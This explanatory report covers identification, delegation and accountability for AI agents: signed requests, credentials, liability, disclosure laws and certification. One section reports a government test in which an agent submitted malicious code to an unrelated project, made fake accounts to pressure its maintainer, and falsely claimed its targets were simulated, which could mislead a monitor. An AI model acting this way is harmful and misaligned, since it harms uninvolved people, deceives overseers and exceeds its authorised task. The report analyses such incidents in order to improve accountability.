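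*Agent cards*, files in which operators describe their agents, are meant to give the shopkeeper more information. Cloudflare's sample lists a purpose, the pages the agent visits, and an expected rate of 10 requests per second on average and 100 at most. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an early draft, takes most of its fields from the forms that software already uses to register with login services. Operators write their own cards, so the fraudster can describe Hampr as a trusted shopping agent. But the shop can check some of the card's claims against what the agent does. If Hampr's card lists 10 requests per second and Hampr sends 500, the shop has grounds to block it.

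A *registry* is a list of such agents, and its value depends on who checks the entries. A registry that accepts every valid key would list Hampr beside Hamper. If the operator investigated names, they could reject Hampr, but somebody would have to decide which names are too similar, as a judge does in a trademark case.

### From the agent to its principal

Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, and even two signatures on one request don't establish it. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature over the first. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

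A *delegation credential* is a signed statement that an agent may do certain things for its principal. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the user issues this credential. It contains the AI system's identity and properties, the permissions and their limits, some information about the user, and signatures that let others check it. The paper also outlines a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise, auditable rules. Ines is unlikely to manage a private key herself, so her bank, Marlow, could sign on her behalf after she logs in and approves the limits.

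An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. Suppose that Marlow and Hamper issue these two credentials:

| Credential | Signed by | Given to | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marlow, for Ines | Hamper | Candles, up to $40, until 6 pm |
| 2 | Hamper | A checkout agent | This shop only, up to $25, until 5 pm |

The shop uses Marlow's public key, which it must already trust, to check that Marlow signed credential 1. That credential contains Hamper's public key, which the shop uses to check credential 2. Credential 2 contains the checkout agent's public key, which the shop uses to check the signature on the order. Without this last check, anyone who copied the two credentials could use them.

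The order must satisfy every limit in the chain. If *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of actions that credential *i* allows, the last agent may do only what lies in

*L*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *L*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *L*<sub>*n*</sub>

so the checkout agent may buy candles from this shop for up to $25 until 5 pm. If Hamper had written $400 in credential 2, the limit would still be $40. Suppose a box costs $15. One box would pass, but twelve would cost $180 and the shop would refuse the order, even if nobody knew which layer had made the mistake.

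The rule checks each chain separately, so it can miss overspending across chains. Hamper could give two checkout agents $25 each, and together they could spend $50 when Ines allowed only $40, without either agent breaking its own limit. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total, and Ines's bank or card company is best placed to do so.

Ines also needs a way to cancel. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, lists revocation among seven properties that delegation needs, but notes that it can fail when parts of a network lose contact. If Marlow withdraws credential 1, the shop should also reject credential 2, which depends on it. The shop could ask Marlow about each order, but Marlow would then learn where Ines's agent shops. Marlow could instead issue credentials that last a few minutes and stop renewing them when Ines cancels. Marlow would then learn less, but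 the agent could still buy until its current credential expired.

### How current schemes divide the work

Three existing schemes each cover part of this problem. Google created the Agent2Agent protocol so that agents from different companies can find and communicate with one another. Its agent cards, which are separate from the Web Bot Auth cards above, can include a signature. OAuth is the standard behind many "Log in with" buttons. A 2020 extension, RFC 8693, lets a login service issue a token that identifies both a user and the software acting for that user. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, applies Web Bot Auth to shopping. According to Rijo, Mastercard's Agent Pay is also based on Web Bot Auth.

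| Scheme | What the signature covers | What it tells a shop about the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent card | A description of the agent, its skills and how to contact it | Nothing |
| OAuth token exchange | A token with an expiry time and, usually, a list of permissions | Who the user is, as the login service knows them |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's request, with different tags for browsing and paying | Optionally, data that helps the shop recognise a returning customer |

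A signed card helps Hamper find the real checkout agent before they start work, but it doesn't authorise any purchase. Visa's protocol is better suited to the shop, which can use it to see whether an agent is there to browse or to pay.

OAuth comes closest to the chain in the candle example. A token can name Ines as the user, the checkout agent as the current actor, and Hamper as an earlier actor. But RFC 8693 includes earlier actors for information only and requires services to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. The shop also relies on the login service to have built the chain correctly instead of checking each link itself. This works well inside one company but is harder between companies, where the shop may have no reason to trust the service that issued the token.

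Cloudflare has begun to offer identity and payment together. Fortune (2026) reports that its customers can get a permanent web address as an identity, assign it to their agents and let those agents spend from a digital wallet. Spending limits are optional, so they wouldn't have helped Ines unless she had set one.

Common rules for delegation are at an early stage. One proposal to the IETF, by Sharif, defines an agent, its principal and the delegation between them, but no working group has adopted it. In November 2026 the IETF held an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). Cloudflare announced a coalition on the subject the same month but did not name its members (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

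### Gatekeepers, small operators and tracking

Anyone can publish a key, but the large networks decide how much access it gives to the sites they protect. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's programme is centralised. Operators have to apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. Crawlbase, which sells crawling services and so has an interest in the matter, notes that Cloudflare added the signatures to its programme on July 1, 2025, the day it also began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial of charging them for access.

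Supporters can reply that the protocol itself requires nobody's permission. A site and an agent don't need a prior relationship, any site can run the check, and several competing networks do. This is a good answer to the fear that Cloudflare owns the standard, but a weaker one for an operator whose customers need to reach sites behind Cloudflare. Browserbase, which rents browsers to agents and works with Cloudflare, concedes that the usefulness of such an identity depends on how many partners accept it. A public list outside any one network's control could help, though Meunier and Major observed in March that someone would still have to govern it.

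Small operators can sign easily, since it takes only a domain, a key pair and a small file, but a minimum traffic level excludes new agents regardless of how they behave. Small operators can instead use AWS, which signs for AgentCore customers and registers them with the main networks. They then depend on Amazon, and as long as customers share a key, a site that blocks it because of one bad customer blocks them all.

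Meunier and Major also reply that a missing signature is no evidence against the sender, and that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. They can't enforce this, since each site sets its own policy. Crawlbase already sees access splitting between signed and unsigned requests. A fairer policy would admit unknown agents at a low request rate, because an agent that loads a few pages an hour can't overload a site. Sites would require stronger proof only before a login or a payment.

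Tracking is the third objection, and the draft's protection against it has weakened. The March version banned keys that belong to a particular person. The September version only explains that such keys expose personal information and that a key for a company or role avoids this. The risk is greatest for people who run their own agents. A ChatGPT user shares a key with many others, but in the draft's own example, Alice's agent signs as agent.alice.example, which would identify her to every site it visited.

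Sites have a legitimate reason to want more than a shared key. If one ChatGPT user abuses a shop, blocking chatgpt.com would shut out all the others. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can now act against a single account behind a shared agent through a "Hashed User ID". Whether two sites could use such an identifier to follow the same person depends on how the agent's company calculates it. A safer version would be

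identifier = Hash(secret, user, site)

where only the agent's company knows the secret. The shop would then see the same value each time Ines's agent returned, but another shop would see a different one.

Cloudflare's main reply to the tracking objection is *anonymous credentials*. An issuer checks something about a visitor, such as whether they solved a puzzle, and gives them tokens. The visitor later presents a token to a site, which can confirm that the token is genuine but can't link it to an earlier visit. Cloudflare says one such system, Privacy Pass, already handles billions of tokens a day. In June 2026, Cloudflare and the makers of the Chrome, Firefox and Edge browsers announced a related scheme called PACT, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

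Even with tokens, a site may still recognise a visitor by internet address, cookies or timing. Cloudflare admits that issuers could start to demand more, such as a recent device or an Apple or Google account, which would exclude people who have neither. Search Engine Journal expects PACT, which is meant to protect privacy, to give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure that agents use.

According to Cloudflare, a system can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. An anonymous token could help the candle shop limit how often an agent visits, but the shop still wouldn't know whom to call about an order for twelve boxes of candles. The shop doesn't need a name when an agent is only browsing, but for an order it needs at least a company that can reach the customer. Ines's bank could fill that role without giving the shop her identity.

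## Which guarantees accountability needs

Accountability for an AI system involves at least five tasks: compensating a victim, stopping an agent, correcting or withdrawing a model, sanctioning a wrongdoer, and building a reputation. Each requires different information about the source, which here can be a model, a company or an agent. For example, Ines doesn't need to know which model misread her order to get a refund for the candles, and Heron Labs can repair the model without learning her name.

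Methods of identification can offer five guarantees:

- *Same source as before*: the agent or service behind this action is also behind certain earlier ones, even if nobody knows who runs it.
- *Named legal entity*: a court can reach a particular person or company.
- *Model and version*: a particular release of a particular model produced the output.
- *Principal and authority*: the agent acted for a particular person or organisation, within stated limits.
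- *Lasting record*: nobody can later alter or deny the account of what happened.

The table gives the usual case for each task.

| Task | Same source as before | Named legal entity | Model and version | Principal and authority | Lasting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate a victim | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Stop an agent | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Correct or withdraw a model | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
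| Sanction a wrongdoer | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Build a reputation | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |

A victim needs somebody who can pay compensation, and that doesn't have to be whoever caused the harm. Under the CMA's guidance, a British business answers for its agent even if another company built it. One harmful act is enough for a claim, so the victim doesn't need to link it to earlier ones. Which model the agent used matters only if the victim sues the model's developer or the companies later divide the compensation between them, and the agent's authority matters only if somebody disputes it. The victim usually needs a record to prove what happened, but the defendant often holds the only logs. If a company fails to produce a record, courts can make up for it by presuming facts against that company.

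To stop an agent, a website has to recognise it on its next visit, or the company hosting it has to find the right running process. Neither needs the owner's legal name, since a host can suspend an account it knows only by number. Proof can also be gathered after the agent has stopped. Knowing which model the agent runs on doesn't help, because a website that blocked every agent using that model would shut out many harmless ones. If the agent can spend money, though, someone must know who gave it that permission and can withdraw it.

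Only correcting a model always requires knowing the model and version. The model's name usually identifies its developer, but anyone can run a model whose weights are public, so withdrawing one means finding the companies that host it. Heron Labs usually needs the exact prompt, settings and answer to reproduce the fault. An ordinary log of these is enough unless the provider has a reason to falsify it, as a reseller would if it had substituted a cheaper model. Heron Labs doesn't need to know who asked the question or whether the same agent had failed before.

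A regulator can fine only a person or organisation that exists in law. It also has to establish whether the principal ordered the harm or the agent exceeded its instructions, and the accused will dispute the evidence, so the record has to withstand a challenge. Links to earlier conduct are relevant if the regulator alleges a pattern, and the model's name is relevant if the operator blames the developer. A penalty deters a calculating fraudster only if

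*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that investigators identify and punish the fraudster, *S* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. With a gain of $1,000 and a fine of $10,000, *p* has to exceed 10%. Better identification raises *p*, so smaller fines can deter.

An agent needs a persistent identity to build a reputation, but not a legal name. Buyers can rely on a brand without knowing who owns it, and they could rely on an agent's signing key in the same way. Reviewers don't need to know whom the agent was acting for. Old reviews become less informative if the agent moves to another model, and a site that publishes ratings needs some proof that they come from real customers. But an agent's owner can escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. When a new name costs as little as a web domain, sites have good reason to place little trust in newcomers.

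### A wrong medical answer from a reseller

Suppose a clinic buys access to Heron 3 from an anonymous reseller, asks about a drug, and gives a patient the dangerous dose that the answer recommends. The patient can claim against the clinic, which has a name, an address and a duty to check, regardless of which model answered.

The clinic will find it harder to recover its own losses. Most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had no verifiable owner, so there may be nobody to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, gives sellers a reason to avoid such suppliers. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month. The directive treats software as a product but excludes mere information, so it is unclear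 how courts would classify a wrong answer.

The medical case also shows that a guarantee of only the model and version is too narrow. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the resellers' version of one model passed the fingerprint test but did far worse than the official one on medical questions. If Heron Labs learned only that Heron 3 had produced the dangerous answer, its engineers might search for a fault in a model that works properly. The guarantee should therefore also cover the settings and the exact prompt that reached the model. An attested server could supply both by signing them with the answer.

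### An unauthorised purchase

In the candle case, the order for twelve boxes far exceeded the limit in Marlow's signed credential. If the shop accepted the order, it ignored a limit it could have checked and should refund Ines, whether or not anyone identifies Heron 3.

The dispute is harder to settle if the credential had no limit. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract without a person reviewing it, so the shop could argue that the sale was valid. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) points out that linking an agent to a legal identity could provide evidence that it made a contract for a particular principal. But that link wouldn't show whether Ines typed "1" or "12".

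Marlow holds the log of what Ines typed and would lose money if the log supported her. Signing the log when she placed the order would make later changes detectable, provided that she also received a copy. It wouldn't stop Marlow's software from recording the wrong number. A confirmation screen on her phone that showed "12 boxes, $180" before the purchase would address both problems and might have prevented the order. The same record would count against her if she had typed twelve by mistake.

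### Fake accounts in a government test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models' hacking skills in July 2026, deliberately leaving the internet connected and some of the usual safeguards off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. The agent then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. A person refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

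AISI needed very little information about the source to stop the agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour, including the harmless ones. The maintainer could tell less about the source, because the accounts had false names and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. GitHub, which hosts the project, could have blocked an account without stopping the agent using it. If AISI had stopped only that agent, later agents could still have used its accounts.

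Signed requests wouldn't have protected the maintainer either, because an agent that invents people can also leave its requests unsigned. The affected users learned who was responsible because AISI came forward and worked with GitHub to notify them.

Järviniemi and colleagues could investigate the cause because AISI had kept the full transcript. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked, although when asked directly they answered that this would harm real people. Investigators therefore knew where to start from the model's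 name, but fixing only Mythos 5 would have left the same fault in other companies' models.

The transcript also contained a false excuse, the model's repeated statement that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. A lasting record can preserve false statements, so investigators have to compare a model's explanations with what the agent did.

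It would not have been obvious whom to sanction. AISI was both operator and principal, and nobody there had asked the agent to deceive anyone, but the instructions didn't rule it out. In this case, a record of the agent's authority would mainly have shown that gap in the instructions.

### Proposals for identifying agents

*IDs for AI Systems* proposed an ID with two parts. One is an identifier that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. The other is a set of attributes, such as a link to the developer's safety documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it. In one scenario, a scam agent hands its phone calls to several sub-agents hosted by different companies. The phone company logs each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. According to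 the paper, the police could instead trace internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time in this case.

Signatures can stop someone from inventing an ID in another company's name, but a user can break the chain between agents by copying the text of one conversation into a new one. An attacker who misused a genuine ID could also get an innocent person accused. The proposal therefore says IDs should not be the sole evidence in an investigation. It recommends limited trials, mainly for large payments and contact with people, and suggests that services slow down agents without IDs rather than refuse them.

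In January 2025, Chan and colleagues included IDs in a wider plan for "agent infrastructure". They distinguished an ID, which refers to an agent instance, from *identity binding*, which verifies a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep the name from the public and reveal it when the law requires, much as a number plate lets the police find a driver whom other motorists can't identify. The plan also covers ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Unlike IDs, which are useful only if other parties recognise them, an undo function helps even if few companies adopt it. Ines would benefit more from being able to cancel the order than from knowing Hamper's instance number.

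Experts have since treated these ideas as promising but unproven. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in a November update that it was too early to know whether they would work at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) said infrastructure for agents was increasingly important but less mature for detecting and remedying harm.

Chocron and colleagues developed an alternative that doesn't require every agent to have an ID. Someone with authority to investigate places a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference number, where the agent will read it. The company hosting the model then searches its logs for that phrase within a short period and finds the account that paid for the session. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide. To trace operators who filter or rewrite incoming text, the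 researchers built the signal into information the agent needs for its task. The maintainer's project could in principle have used this method against the fake accounts, since the method needs no cooperation from the agent. It can't trace an agent that runs on its owner's machines, and it works only if the host keeps logs and answers requests.

Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean linking an agent to a person. They object that this leaves nobody to deter when the person couldn't have controlled the agent. They propose the *A-corp*, a company that AI systems run and people own. It would hold money and computing power, and a digital certificate would authorise each of its acts. A court could seize those assets, so the AI systems running the company would have a reason to obey the law and to keep out agents with other goals. Owners would have to disclose their identities, and CLS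 Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that changes of ownership would go on a public record.

An A-corp would suit contracts, because a business could refuse to deal with an agent that had no certificate. It seems less suited to wrongdoing, since an agent can create fake accounts without showing a certificate. Victims could also recover little from an A-corp with few assets.

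Several companies may share responsibility for one task. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while real systems split a request among agents from different companies. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would give every AI identity a designated human owner, so each agent would have a contact, but this doesn't determine how much each company owes. A simple rule would let the victim claim compensation from the company she dealt with, which would then have to recover the money from the others.

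### What the law requires

Most disclosure laws require that people be told AI is involved, but not which AI. In Europe the main rule is Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Its duties for providers and deployers took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* gives a later date for certain systems already on the market. A 2026 amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as recruitment.

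| Rule | Start date | Must people learn that AI is involved? | Must they learn which AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(1), systems that interact with people | August 2, 2026 | Yes, unless it is obvious | No |
| EU Article 50(2), generated text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for certain existing systems | Yes, through a machine-readable mark | No |
| EU Article 50(4), deepfakes and some published text | August 2, 2026 | Yes, with exceptions | No |
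| EU Article 12, logs for high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | No | No |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Yes, if a bot would otherwise deceive people to sell something or influence a vote | No |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | 2024, amended in 2025 | Yes, if a customer clearly asks, and in some high-risk dealings with licensed professionals | No |
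| California's law on AI messages to patients | January 2025 | Yes, unless a licensed professional reviewed the message | No, but the message must explain how to reach a person |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026, under a 2025 amendment | Yes | Yes, for images, video and audio |

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to identifying the source. It requires large AI providers to embed hidden data giving the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier, where technically feasible. But it applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users and excludes text, so it would not have covered the medical answer or the candle order. The system named in the data may also be a product, such as Hamper, rather than the model inside it.

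Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The Act also requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a victim who discovers the harm after seven months may find that the log has been deleted. *Who Governs the Machine?* links its demand for tamper-evident records to Article 12, but the article doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

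Another part of the Act may do more for victims by imposing the provider's legal duties on any company that puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system. This links the brand people see to a company that must answer for the system, even if they never learn which model the system uses.

### What identification costs

Identity binding requires someone to collect personal information, which can leak. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and inhibit unusual ideas. Attackers could also use persistent IDs to pick out the agents of wealthy users. These risks are hard to justify for ordinary browsing, because a site can block an agent or track its reliability without a legal name. They are easier to justify for a large payment, but even then an intermediary could hold the name.

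Records are expensive to keep and search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests, but overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which software flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. This search found no further incidents of similar severity. Few operators could afford a search of that size, so they should decide in advance which actions need a detailed record. Payments and messages to strangers are good candidates.

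People may also take a verified identity as a sign of good conduct. If the agent in the July test had signed its code submission with AISI's genuine key, the maintainer would have known that it came from a respected public institute, but the code would still have been malicious.

### Certification marks

Trademark law has different marks for identity and conduct. An ordinary trademark identifies a product's source without guaranteeing a particular standard. A *certification mark*, such as the UL mark on electrical goods, indicates that someone else's product meets a standard set by the mark's owner. Under the US Lanham Act, the owner must control how others use the mark, may not sell that kind of product under the mark, and may not refuse to certify anyone who meets the standard. An owner who breaks these rules can lose the registration.

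A similar mark for shopping agents might certify that an agent asks for confirmation before spending more than $50. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could also cover which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive information. They caution that some claims may be impossible to verify. A tester can check for a confirmation screen but can't guarantee that an agent will never deceive anyone.

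A certifier can also fail to do its job. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites, and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of the sites it certified. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

A seal can have this effect if dishonest sellers want it more than honest ones do. Suppose that 3% of agents are dishonest, and that half of the dishonest operators and a fifth of the honest ones apply for a certificate that nobody refuses. The dishonest share of certified agents is then

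(0.03 × 0.5) / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.2) ≈ 7%

compared with about 2% of uncertified agents. A customer who relied on the certificate would more than triple her risk. If the certifier tested applicants and rejected 90% of the dishonest ones but none of the honest ones, the dishonest share of certified agents would fall to about 0.8%.

The certificate's value therefore depends on the tests behind it, so the certifier should publish its methods and how many applicants fail. The certifier also has to tie the certificate to something that stays the same. If Hamper passed the tests while running on Heron 3, the certificate should list that version and lapse when Hamper's maker changes the model.
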